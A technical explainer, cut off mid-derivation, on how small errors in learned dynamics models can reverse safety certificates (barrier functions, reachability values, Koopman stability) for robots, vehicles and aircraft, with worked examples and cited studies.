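# How small errors in learned dynamics models can invert safety certificates

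## What a safety certificate proves and where a learned model enters

A safety certificate is a function or a set of states whose checked properties prove that a system with given dynamics never enters its unsafe states. Engineers use certificates for robots, cars and aircraft, both to judge a controller before it runs and to correct its commands while it runs. Every such proof depends on the dynamics, the equations that govern the system's motion. For many machines, nobody can write accurate equations by hand, so engineers fit a learned dynamics model to recorded data. This model is a function, often a neural network, that predicts the next state (or the state's rate of change) from the current state and input. A certificate proved on the model is strictly a proof about the model, and it can fail to transfer to the real machine even when the model predicts very well on average. A region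 that is safe on the model may be unsafe in reality, or the reverse.

### A cart on a short track

Picture a motorised cart on a straight track. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, set a task of this kind: positions run from −1 to 1, and the cart must stay within 0.9 of the centre. (Their cart also balances a pole. Without the pole the arithmetic is easy to follow.)

The *state* of the cart is everything one needs in order to predict its future, here the position $p$ and the velocity $v$, written together as $x = (p, v)$. The *input* $u$ is the motor command, between −1 and 1. In continuous time the dynamics are

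$$\dot p = v, \qquad \dot v = b\,u,$$

where the dot means rate of change and $b$ is the acceleration that a full command produces. A computer that issues one command per tick of length $\Delta t$ works with a discrete-time version, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$, which adds $v\,\Delta t$ to the position and $b\,u\,\Delta t$ to the velocity at each tick. The number $b$ depends on the cart's mass and motor, and somebody has to measure it or learn it from data. The *unsafe set* is every state with $|p| > 0.9$.

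A system can be outside the unsafe set now and still be unable to avoid entering it later. Take $b = 1$ and a cart at $p = 0.6$ that moves right at speed 1. Under full braking it needs a distance of $v^2/(2b) = 0.5$ to stop, and it has 0.3 left before the boundary. The cart is still within bounds, but no command can keep it there. Luo and Ma call such a state irrecoverable.

A proof of safety therefore needs a smaller set that the system never leaves once inside, called a *forward invariant set*. If this set contains the starting state and no unsafe state, the trajectory is safe for all time. For the right-hand end of the track, the natural candidate is the set of states in which the remaining distance is at least the stopping distance. This set is forward invariant only if the controller brakes in time.

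### Barrier functions and the filters built on them

Checking invariance by following every possible trajectory is hopeless, since there are infinitely many. A *barrier function* $h$ replaces that job with a test at each single state. The function is non-negative on the safe set and negative on every unsafe state. In discrete time, the version that Luo and Ma use requires that

$$h(f(x)) \ge 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad h(x) \ge 0 .$$

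The proof is a one-line induction: if $h$ is non-negative now, it is non-negative at the next tick, and so at the one after. In continuous time the usual condition is

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha\, h,$$

with $\alpha$ a positive constant. It lets $h$ shrink, but no faster than the exponential decay $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero.

At the boundary of the set, where $h = 0$, the condition reduces to $\dot h \ge 0$, which means the motion must point inward or along the boundary. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this test to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. A state can leave the set only through the boundary, but the modern condition also applies everywhere inside, for a practical reason given in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026). A rule that acts only at the boundary lets the system arrive there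 at full speed, and it constrains the input only on a set of states with zero volume. The factor $\alpha$ spreads the braking over the approach to the boundary.

A *control barrier function* extends the idea to systems with inputs. At every state, at least one allowed input must satisfy the condition. For the cart moving right, take remaining distance minus stopping distance,

$$h = 0.9 - p - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad \dot h = -v\,(1 + u).$$

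Full braking, $u = -1$, makes $\dot h$ zero, which is always at least $-\alpha h$ inside the set. So $h$ passes.

The same inequality also shows which inputs are acceptable, and a *safety filter* makes use of that. A driver, or a learned controller, proposes a command, and the filter replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the condition. When the input enters the dynamics linearly, as it does in most mechanical systems, finding the closest command is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve in real time. For the cart no solver is necessary, because the condition rearranges to

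$$u \le \frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1 .$$

With $b = 1$, $\alpha = 2$ and a speed of 0.6, a cart at $p = 0.2$ has $h = 0.52$, and the driver can accelerate at up to 73% of full command. At $p = 0.6$ and the same speed, $h$ is 0.12 and the limit drops to −0.6, so the cart must brake at 60% of full command or harder, regardless of the driver's input.

Filters of this family have flown on a fighter jet. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*) installed one, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, and tested it at 14 test points in September 2024. Guardrails computes whether a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, would still keep the aircraft within its limits, and blends the pilot's commands into that manoeuvre as the margin shrinks. The pilots deliberately tried to break several limits, including an altitude ceiling, and Guardrails held them back.

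### The reachability value function

For the cart it was easy to guess $h$. In general there is no recipe for a control barrier function, and different valid choices certify safe sets of different sizes. The *reachability value function* leaves nothing to guess. Let $l(x)$ be the safety margin at this instant, for the cart $0.9 - |p|$. The value $V(x)$ is the worst margin that the best possible control can still guarantee from $x$ onward, and it satisfies the recursion

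$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, l(x),\ \max_{u} V\big(f(x,u)\big) \Big\}.$$

The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the current margin and the worst margin from the next tick on, assuming the controller picks the input that makes the worst later margin as large as possible. If this value is negative, the controller cannot avoid failure.

One way to solve the recursion is to start with $V = l$ on a grid of states and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. The first pass marks the states that must fail within one tick, the next pass marks those that must fail within two, and the bad region grows backward from the end of the track until it stops changing. On a fine grid, the cart's answer approaches the stopping-distance formula above, even though the recursion doesn't use that formula. The states with $V \ge 0$ form the largest safe set. A filter can then let the proposed command through if the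 predicted next state has $V \ge 0$, and otherwise apply the command that maximises $V$.

This takes a lot of computation. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) solve the continuous-time version for a simple car on a race track, using a grid of about 159 million points to cover the car's five state variables. They put the practical limit at roughly six variables, and beyond that researchers mostly train neural networks to approximate $V$ or $h$.

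### From logged data to a deployed filter

None of the formulas so far works without $f$. When $f$ is unknown, the common route has four stages: record states and inputs from the real system, fit a model $\hat f$ to the record, construct a certificate for $\hat f$, and run a filter that evaluates the certificate. (If the record consists of camera images, an encoder first compresses them into a latent state, and the model predicts in that representation.) Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the usual training objective for neural network models, a mean squared error over the $N$ recorded transitions:

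$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} \big\| x_{j+1} - \hat f(x_j, u_j) \big\|^2 .$$

This formula is an average, so each state counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the log. If the cart was near the middle of the track for most of the recording, the fit mostly reflects that region. Neither $h$ nor $V$ appears in the formula, so it does not distinguish a harmless error from one that pushes the predicted state across the boundary of the safe set.

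From the second stage on, $\hat f$ replaces $f$. The barrier condition becomes an inequality about $\hat f$, the recursion looks up $V(\hat f(x,u))$, and the filter compares commands by their predicted effects. This substitution is hard to avoid because the barrier condition contains the real dynamics explicitly, as *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) points out, so nobody can enforce it directly when the dynamics are unknown. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) adds that the size of the violation caused by the mismatch can be observed only after the system has applied the input and reached the next state. Schoellig and colleagues note that models learned from finite data inevitably carry error and that stability guarantees are valid only under the assumptions behind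 them.

The F-16 flights are a small, clear example of this, although the model came from physics rather than data. Singletary and colleagues treat the aircraft as a point mass, neglect wind, and assume that the load factor (the g-force on the pilot) follows its command with a simple lag and never overshoots. Under that model, keeping the command between 0.2 and 4 g guarantees that the load stays in the same range. In flight, the measured load went past its limits by fractions of a g because the real actuators behave less simply. Nobody was at risk, but the guarantee that held for the model did not hold for the aircraft.

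Ames and colleagues note that a controller that also satisfies the barrier condition outside the safe set will drive the state back if noise or modelling errors push it out. This helps against a passing disturbance, but it helps less when the filter evaluates the condition with the wrong dynamics, because the inequality that guarantees the return may then not hold. *V-OCBF* (2025), which builds a filter from offline data, reports a robustness test on an autonomous ground vehicle in which random noise of up to 20% of the possible control action lowered the safety rate only mildly. The noise is meant to represent errors in the learned dynamics, but it seems a weak substitute. It has mean zero and changes at every step, so much of it cancels, whereas a fitted model makes the same mistake each time the system returns to the same state and input.

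### Two ways for the verdict to be wrong

Suppose the real cart has $b = 1$ and the fitted model has $\hat b = 1.1$, so the model's brakes are 10% too strong. With a tick of 0.02, its one-step velocity error never exceeds 0.002 and its mean squared error is at most 0.000004, which most people would consider excellent. In the model, a cart at $p = 0.42$ with speed 1 stops at 0.875, within bounds, and the value is about +0.03. The real cart stops at 0.92 even under full braking, and the true value is −0.02. This is a *false safe verdict*, meaning that the certificate holds on the model but the real system is unsafe.

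Suppose the fit errs by the same amount in the other direction, so that $\hat b = 0.9$, and the cart is at $p = 0.38$. The model predicts that the cart will stop at 0.936, so the certificate fails, but the real cart would stop at 0.88 with room to spare. This is a *false unsafe verdict*. Wang and colleagues consider the two mistakes unequal because a false safe verdict can directly cause a failure, while a false unsafe one reduces performance.

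To *invert* a certificate means to reverse its verdict, in either direction. Weakening a guarantee does not count. If model error makes the true value at some state 0.25 instead of the expected 0.30, the state is still safe and the verdict is still correct. Inversion occurs only if the error uses up the whole margin, the amount by which the condition holds beyond its minimum. Margins are thinnest at the boundary of the safe set. According to the $h$ built with $\hat b = 1.1$, full braking should keep $\dot h$ at zero there, but on the real cart it gives $\dot h \approx -0.09\,v$, and the state leaves the safe set.

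A verdict can also be wrong when the dynamics are perfectly known, because a neural network that represents $h$ or $V$ may approximate the correct function badly. The literature does not always distinguish this error from error in the dynamics model. Wang and colleagues scored every method in their race-track comparison on the car's exact equations, so no error in a dynamics model contributed to their results. One hand-derived barrier function, whose construction ignores the limits on acceleration, had a false safe rate of 25.5%. A neural barrier function had a false safe rate of zero and a false unsafe rate of 36.8%.

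Certificate error can also be addressed separately from model error. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, train neural certificates and then pass them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for any state at which a logical formula fails. The solvers they use are sound, meaning that they never report that no violating state exists when one does. This check establishes whether the network satisfies the barrier conditions for the dynamics it was given, but not whether those dynamics are correct. Luo and Ma make the same distinction in their experiments. They used only tasks with two to four state variables, to avoid confusing a failure to learn accurate dynamics with a failure to provide safety given an approximate model, and on those tasks their method trained without a single violation. They identify the dynamics model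 as the main obstacle in higher dimensions, because learning one that predicts well over long horizons takes far more data.

For the cart with $\hat b = 1.1$, a solver would correctly confirm that $h$ satisfies the barrier condition on the model, but the cart at $p = 0.42$ would still run past 0.9.

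## Why low average error does not protect the boundary of a safe set

Forward invariance depends only on the motion at the edge of a set, while a model's average error mostly reflects states well inside it. A model with low average error can therefore be wrong about whether the set is invariant, even for a system with a single state variable.

### Nagumo's condition

The test at the boundary comes from a theorem that Nagumo proved in 1942, and *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) restates it in modern terms. Take a closed set $S$ and a system $\dot x = f(x)$ with exactly one trajectory from each starting state. The *tangent cone* $T_S(x)$ contains the velocities at $x$ that point into the set or run along its edge. The set is forward invariant if and only if

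$$f(x) \in T_S(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in S .$$

At an interior point every velocity belongs to the tangent cone, so the condition holds there automatically. When a barrier function describes the set as $h \ge 0$ and its gradient $\nabla h$ is not zero at the edge, the condition becomes

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{wherever } h(x) = 0 .$$

This is the inequality $\dot h \ge 0$ that the braking cart barely satisfied. *Positive Invariance Condition for Continuous Dynamical Systems Based on Nagumo Theorem* (2022) works out the tangent cones of polyhedra, cones and ellipsoids. With linear dynamics and a bounded polyhedron, checking the corners is enough, so whether a square is invariant depends on the velocity at only four points.

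Suppose the set passes the test on a model $\hat f$. On the real system,

$$\nabla h \cdot f \;=\; \nabla h \cdot \hat f \;+\; \nabla h \cdot (f - \hat f) .$$

The first term on the right is the model's margin at that boundary point. The second is the component of the model error that points across the boundary. If this component points outward and exceeds the margin, the real system leaves the set there and the verdict is wrong. Error along the boundary does not affect the verdict, whatever its size.

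Where the predicted motion runs along the edge of the set, the margin is zero, so even the smallest outward error can carry the system out. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) proves a stricter version of the theorem, which requires the velocity to point strictly inward. The proof adds a small disturbance to the dynamics, and a set that passes the stricter test stays invariant under that disturbance. Formal methods build on this by matching the inward margin to a bound on the model error.

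### A close fit with the wrong verdict

Let the real system be $x_{k+1} = 1.01\,x_k$ and the fitted model $x_{k+1} = 0.99\,x_k$. The state is safe while $|x| \le 1$. On data spread evenly over the safe set, the model has a root-mean-square error of $0.02/\sqrt 3$, or about 0.012, and accounts for 99.96% of the variance in the next state.

In the model, the state shrinks by 1% at each step. From the edge at $x = 1$ the next state is 0.99, so the set is invariant under the model with a margin of 0.01. (In discrete time the check applies to the next state instead of the velocity, because a system can jump over the edge from slightly inside, but the margin works the same way.) The real state grows by 1% at each step, so the real next state from the edge is 1.01. The model's error there is 0.02, twice the margin. A real system that starts at 0.9 reaches 0.994 after ten steps and leaves the set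 on the eleventh, at 1.004, where the model predicts 0.81.

The 99.96% figure is misleading because consecutive states are nearly equal, so any model that roughly copies the current state scores well. Predicting that the next state equals the current one gives a root-mean-square error of 0.006, half that of the fitted model. Safety here depends on the change from one step to the next, and the model gets the sign of that change wrong everywhere except at zero.

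An ordinary fit to noisy data could produce this model. Without noise, a straight-line fit would recover the slope of 1.01 exactly. But with 100 transitions and noise of standard deviation 0.12 on each recorded next state, the standard error of the slope is about 0.02, so the model's slope error is unremarkable. More data would shrink the error, but no fixed level of accuracy is always enough. If the true slope is 1.001 and the model's is 0.999, the root-mean-square error falls to 0.0012, but the safety certificate is just as wrong. The system that starts at 0.9 still leaves the set, though it takes 106 steps instead of 11.

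Exchanging the two maps produces a false unsafe verdict. The real system now contracts toward zero and never leaves the set, but the model predicts that it will leave. The average error is the same as before, and an engineer who trusts the model will reject a safe set.

### An input with the reversed effect

In a system with inputs, an error can do more than spoil a verdict, because the filter acts on it. Let $x \ge 0$ be safe, let the input lie between −2 and 2, and let the system drift toward the boundary:

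$$\dot x = -0.1 - 0.05\,u \ \ \text{(real)}, \qquad \dot x = -0.1 + 0.05\,u \ \ \text{(model)} .$$

With $h = x$, the filter requires $-0.1 + 0.05\,u \ge 0$ at $x = 0$, so it raises any proposed input below 2 to $u = 2$. The real velocity is then −0.2. Without the filter, an input of zero would have given a velocity of −0.1, so the filter doubles the speed at which the system leaves the safe set. An input of $u = -2$ would have held the system at the boundary.

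The filter starts doing harm before the system reaches the boundary. With $\alpha = 1$ in the barrier condition, it requires $u \ge 2 - 20x$, so it overrides an idle driver once $x$ falls below 0.1. The system then reaches the boundary in 0.69 seconds, compared with 1 second without the filter. If the input range were wider, the filter would command an even larger input once $x$ became negative. Ames and colleagues describe a pull back to safety for states outside the set, but here the filter would push those states farther away.

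Ordinary training data can hide this error almost completely. The velocity error is $0.1\,|u|$. If the log contains only inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, the root-mean-square error is about 0.006, and any sensor noise would swamp the difference between the two signs. At $u = 2$ the error is 0.2, some 35 times larger. (The effect of an input is a derivative of the prediction, and a low prediction error constrains derivatives poorly.)

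*Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty* (2020) treats the input term as an uncertain gain that multiplies the controller's command. With such a gain, the model alone is not enough to verify that a given input is safe. Some methods remove part of this uncertainty by assumption. *Safety-Constrained Learning and Control using Scarce Data and Reciprocal Barriers* (2021) points out that several competing approaches require a positive definite input matrix, which in one dimension means that the sign of the input's effect is known in advance. The paper's own method estimates the matrix from data on the current trajectory.

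### How averaging hides a local error

In both examples, the error was spread smoothly over the state space. Real models often predict well in most places and badly in a small region. Suppose a model is exact on 99% of the logged states and wrong by 0.2 on the other 1%. Its mean absolute error is 0.002. Root-mean-square error gives large errors more weight, but it is still only 0.02, a tenth of the local error. If the bad 1% is a strip along the boundary, and the margin there is 0.1, the certificate can fail along the whole boundary despite the low average error. A held-out test set from the same log won't reveal the problem, because the strip makes up 1% of that too.

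Operators keep machines away from their limits, so logs contain little data near the boundary of the safe set. Evenly spread data would cover the boundary well in high dimensions. In a 100-dimensional cube, for example, 63% of the volume lies in an outer layer whose thickness is 1% of the distance from a face to the centre.

An average over single steps can also hide an error that grows with time. In *Learning the Right Abstraction*, Zhang and Negrut (2026) trained a neural model of an off-road vehicle on data from Chrono, a detailed physics simulator, and gave the network a code for the type of ground. Removing the code barely changed the one-step loss, but it more than doubled the error on flat ground when the model ran on its own predictions. They therefore used this longer test instead of one-step loss to choose among versions of the model.

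The same work is also evidence that learned models can be good enough for training control policies. Policies trained entirely inside such a model steered a tracked vehicle to 100 of 100 goals when Zhang and Negrut ran them in Chrono, the simulator that had produced the training data. The test did not cover real hardware, but it did show how the policies performed in closed loop, which average one-step error does not measure.

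### Filtered operation differs from the training data

Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, note that a safety filter alters the proposed controls by design, so the states it encounters in use differ from those in its training data. The direction of this shift is predictable because barrier certificates modify a policy only when a violation is imminent, as Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues (2018) explain in *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation*. The filter therefore acts close to the boundary, and the model's accuracy elsewhere hardly affects it.

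The model with an error of 0.2 on 1% of the log has an average error of 0.002 on the test set. If the filtered system spends 30% of its time in the strip where that error occurs, its average error during operation is 0.06, thirty times as large.

Optimizing for performance also pushes the system toward the safety boundary. Luo and Ma designed three of their four tasks so that the best policy must operate near this boundary. In one, a pendulum earns the most reward by leaning at the greatest angle at which the motor can still hold it. Any policy that improves at this task moves the pendulum toward states where a small error in the predicted torque determines whether it falls.

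The usual filter also leaves no margin for model error, because the closest acceptable command generally satisfies the model's condition with exact equality. If the errors point outward as often as inward, about half of these commands violate the real condition. Inside the set, a violation only makes $h$ fall somewhat faster than intended, but at the edge it makes the system leave the set.

### Optimisers select for model error

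So far the model errors have been independent of the choice of action. But many controllers compare a large number of actions and choose the one with the best predicted outcome. An action's predicted outcome can be good because the action is good or because the model overestimates it, and the search does not distinguish between the two.

If 100 actions are equally good and the model's errors on them are independent and Gaussian, the action with the best prediction will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. With 10,000 actions, the figure is about 3.9. Similar actions tend to have similar errors, which reduces the effective number of independent candidates, but the bias is always toward overestimating the chosen action.

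The reachability value function takes a maximum over inputs, so one optimistic error can make an unsafe state count as safe. Suppose all 100 actions available in a state lead to failure, each with a true value of −0.1, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. Any single action has a 16% chance of looking safe, but the best of the 100 looks safe almost every time, with an average predicted value of +0.15. The maximum therefore biases the result toward classifying unsafe states as safe, which is the more dangerous mistake.

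Researchers call this *model exploitation*. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives it as one reason why predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) provides a formal account. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value $J$ is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less. A model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

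$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad \text{but} \quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi) .$$

If the system earns one point for every step inside the safe set, such a model ranks the less safe policy first. The paper proves that an inverted pair exists whenever policies can vary continuously, unless the model ranks all policies exactly as reality does or either the model or reality gives every policy the same value. The geometric argument is that if some small change of policy raises the value in reality and lowers it in the model, the policies before and after the change are an inverted pair. If no such change exists, the rankings must be identical.

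On its own this theorem is weaker than it sounds, since the two policies may differ by a negligible amount. The paper's second result limits the size of the inversion and seems more useful. Let the reward per step lie between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest inversion that one is willing to tolerate. Let $\delta$ be the largest gap, over all states and actions, between the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any set of next states. No larger inversion is possible as long as the effective planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count, is at most

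$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2} .$$

For $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the limit is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate raises the limit only to 101. $\delta$ is the worst-case error over every state and action, so a low average error does not bound it.

### Measured cases of exploitation

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, showed the effect by testing a planner's intermediate plans. They used DINO-WM, a published world model that predicts image features, on a task where an agent must go through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in the true simulator.

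Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds of search. It fell to 39% after 30 rounds and to 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The researchers also executed 50 competing candidates at rounds 10 and 20. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20, so by then the planner was selecting mostly on model error.

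The source of the error resembles the reversed input above. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the recorded images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates with a normal validation loss, and it predicted that actions would move the position half as far as they really do. The planner then chose actions that were too large. Limiting actions to the range of the training data raised the success rate only to 52%.

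Tian and colleagues repeated the test on 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the loss was at most 8%. They also found a partial fix that leaves the world model unchanged. A small network infers the planned actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose inferred actions differ from the planned ones. On the door task, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%.

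These experiments counted missed goals, not safety violations, and the agent followed its plan without looking again. Replanning helps a good deal. With searches of only 10 rounds and a second plan after the first, the same planner solved 88% of the door problems without any repair. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans by gradient steps inside a learned model, also reports little sign of exploitation. In a task that required swinging up a two-link pendulum, predicted and actual returns stayed close over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper attributes this to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step, but acknowledges that models of other environments may be less accurate. Exploitation is common, but a system that looks only a few steps ahead and corrects itself often can avoid most of it. These methods help a safety certificate less, because the certificate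 must hold for the whole future and the system may not be able to recover from leaving the safe set even once.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) built a safety filter by computing a reachability value function inside a world model trained on images. In one test, a simulated car moving at constant speed had to steer around a circular obstacle. The training data held 1,000 expert trajectories, which never entered the unsafe set, and 50 random ones. Near the unsafe set, the experts always took the correct evasive action, so the data contained little about the effects of other actions there. Without uncertainty awareness, the filter classified unsafe states as safe. In another example, the model "teleported" an imagined car from an obstacle region that the data did not cover to a safe spot. A search for safe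 actions will favour errors of this kind.

Seo and colleagues then had a simulated robot arm pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one, over 1,000 random starts. The task policy failed 41% of the time with no filter and 30% with the plain filter. A filter that also treated highly uncertain predictions as failures reduced the failure rate to 20%, though unfinished attempts rose from 1% to 8%. The ten-point gap between the filters roughly measures the harm from trusting unfamiliar predictions. The remaining failures must have come from other causes or from prediction errors that the uncertainty estimates missed.

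The stage at which the learned model is used also matters. *V-OCBF* compares two designs on a ground vehicle over 500 runs. When the filter used learned dynamics only at run time, to choose commands, the vehicle stayed safe in 98.3% of runs. When the barrier was also trained on the learned dynamics, the rate fell to 94.6%, making unsafe runs about three times as frequent. The paper's explanation is that learned dynamics can lead training toward actions outside the data, which then supply poor targets for the barrier. The two designs also differ in their training method, so the learned model may not account for the whole gap.

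### When new data near the boundary help

The natural response is to collect data where the filter operates and refit the model. *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2019) repeatedly runs the current filter, adds the new data to the old, refits the model, and builds a new filter. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) does the same for a planner, executing its action sequences in the true simulator and training the model on the outcomes. If the process converges, the training data match the states that the system visits in use. A low average error is then better evidence that the model is accurate in those states, but errors near the boundary of the safe set can still be large.

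Gathering new data and refitting the model works best when the error comes from gaps in the training data and the system can fill them without leaving the safe set. Luo and Ma start from a policy that is safe but useless, explore only inside the region they have certified so far, refit, and certify a larger region. The model extrapolates only slightly beyond familiar states in each round. Tabbara and Sibai point out that for other systems, trajectories generated with a half-trained filter may be unsafe. They use only existing data and train the barrier to give lower scores to unfamiliar states.

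The choice of data matters as much as the amount. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) repaired models of small mazes with 1,600 labels, each indicating which of several imagined movements was most realistic. When the movements started from points drawn evenly across a 10-by-10 maze, the share of moves the model predicted correctly rose from 87.6% to 93.2%. When the starting points were concentrated where several copies of the model disagreed, it rose to 97.2%. In a 20-by-20 maze, the advantage shrank to less than two percentage points. A program that knew the true maze supplied the labels, and the experiment measured the model's accuracy but did not test whether a planner could still find the remaining errors.

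For the system with the reversed input, an easy test far inside the safe set can reveal the model's error. Applying $u = 1$ there for a tenth of a second would settle the sign of the input's effect with a reasonable sensor, because the model predicts a velocity of −0.05 and the real one is −0.15. Transitions recorded near the boundary, at $x = 0.01$, would leave the sign in doubt if the inputs were tiny, no matter how many were recorded. The test works far from the boundary because the input has the same effect everywhere. When the effect changes close to the boundary, as a tyre's grip changes near its limit, the test has to take place there.

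Some errors remain no matter how much new data is added. When Tian and colleagues trained their model further on the original faulty position labels, it succeeded on only 42% of 50 door-task problems, compared with 84% when the labels were corrected. A vehicle model with no input for the type of ground has a similar limitation, since the same state and command lead to different outcomes on rock and on soft soil. Simulated data also can't correct the model that generated it. *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function* (2022) runs extra model-based rollouts whenever the state comes close to the constraint, which yields unsafe examples that improve the barrier function without risk to the machine.

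If the dynamics change during operation, old data may no longer describe the system accurately. Ohnishi and colleagues worked with a brushbot, a small robot whose behaviour is hard to model and drifts over time. They update the model at every step and regard some violations as inevitable. They prove that, under certain conditions, the robot returns to the safe set after leaving it.

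## Accurate predictions with wrong derivatives

Whether a system settles or runs away after a small push depends on the derivatives of its dynamics, which measure how much the next state changes when the current state changes slightly. As with the reversed input, a model can have a low prediction error and still get these derivatives wrong, so it can incorrectly predict whether the system is stable.

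### Slopes and stability

An *equilibrium* is a state that the system keeps if nothing disturbs it, such as a pole that balances exactly upright. Measure the state from there, so that the equilibrium is at $x = 0$. Nearby, a smooth system $x_{k+1} = f(x_k)$ behaves almost like the linear system

$$x_{k+1} = F\,x_k ,$$

where the *Jacobian* $F$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$ at zero. (With a single state variable it is just the slope.) Every step multiplies the deviation by $F$ again. If all eigenvalues of $F$ have magnitude below 1, small deviations die out and the equilibrium is *locally stable*. If one of them has magnitude above 1, nearly every small deviation grows. The largest magnitude is the *spectral radius* $\rho(F)$, and it settles the question except when it equals exactly 1.

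Small ellipsoids around a locally stable equilibrium are forward invariant sets, so a stability test on the Jacobian also certifies that a neighbourhood is safe. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) points out that the Jacobian also sets the rates at which nearby trajectories contract or separate. The Jacobian, which is the derivative with respect to the state, is easy to confuse with the derivative with respect to the network's parameters, which backpropagation returns. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) explains that error growth depends on the state derivative.

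Take a real system and a model of it with one state variable:

$$x_{k+1} = 1.1\,x_k \ \ \text{(real)}, \qquad x_{k+1} = 1.1\,x_k - 0.01 \sin(30\,x_k) \ \ \text{(model)} .$$

The model's error never exceeds 0.01, but the model's slope at zero is 1.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, so the model is stable where the real system is unstable. In the model, every state that starts within 0.07 of zero stays within that band and returns to zero. The real state grows by 10% per step and, starting from 0.05, leaves the band on the fourth step. A certificate based on the model would therefore wrongly label the band safe.

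Replacing the sine term with $0.0001 \sin(3000\,x)$ makes the largest error a hundred times smaller but leaves the slope error unchanged. The falsely certified band also becomes a hundred times narrower, so better predictions help at any fixed distance from the equilibrium. Stability depends on the error relative to that distance, and this relative error approaches 30% near zero in both versions.

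Control theorists base their guarantees on the ratio of the model's error to the distance from the equilibrium, and an average test error doesn't bound that ratio. *On the Exponential Stability of Koopman Model Predictive Control* (2025) proves local stability on the real system if the one-step error under control is at most $L\,\|x\|$, for a small enough constant $L$. The survey *An overview of Koopman-based control* (2025) also calls it crucial that the error bound vanish at the equilibrium.

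### Koopman models from scratch

Both works concern *Koopman models*, which turn a nonlinear system into a linear one by adding coordinates. Consider

$$x_1 \to 0.9\,x_1, \qquad x_2 \to 0.5\,x_2 + x_1^2 .$$

The square makes this nonlinear. Now track $z_3 = x_1^2$ as a third coordinate. It evolves as $z_3 \to 0.81\,z_3$, and the second rule becomes $x_2 \to 0.5\,x_2 + z_3$, so all three rules are linear. The mathematician Bernard Koopman described the general idea in 1931. Most systems need infinitely many extra coordinates for an exact result, so engineers settle for a finite number and let a neural network find useful ones. The network is an encoder $\Phi$ that maps the physical state $x$ to a longer latent state $z = \Phi(x)$, which usually contains $x$ itself. Two learned matrices make the prediction:

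$$\hat z_{k+1} = A\,z_k + B\,u_k .$$

A linear model makes the controller easy to compute. A standard method, the *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR), finds the feedback $u = -Kz$ that minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared inputs. Substituting this feedback into the model gives $z_{k+1} = A_{\rm cl}\,z_k$ with $A_{\rm cl} = A - BK$. The usual certificate is $\rho(A_{\rm cl}) < 1$, which LQR guarantees under mild conditions.

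### Two feedback loops

Abuduweili and Liu (2026), in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, point out that this certificate describes a loop that never runs on the robot. In the latent loop, the model feeds on its own predictions, and each predicted $z$ goes straight into the next step. In the deployed loop, the robot measures its real state, encodes it afresh, applies the input, and measures again. The physical Jacobian of the deployed loop is

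$$F = A_f - B_f\,K J ,$$

where $A_f$ and $B_f$ are the derivatives of the real dynamics with respect to state and input, and $J$ is the derivative of the encoder, all at the target. The certificate checks $A_{\rm cl}$, while the robot's stability depends on $F$.

Their smallest example has one physical variable. The real system is $x \to 1.1x + 0.2x^2 + u$, which is unstable at zero without control. The encoder adds the square, $z = (x, x^2)$, and the model is

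$$\hat z_1 = 1.1\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_2 + u, \qquad \hat z_2 = -0.1\,z_1 + 0.9\,z_2 - 0.75\,u .$$

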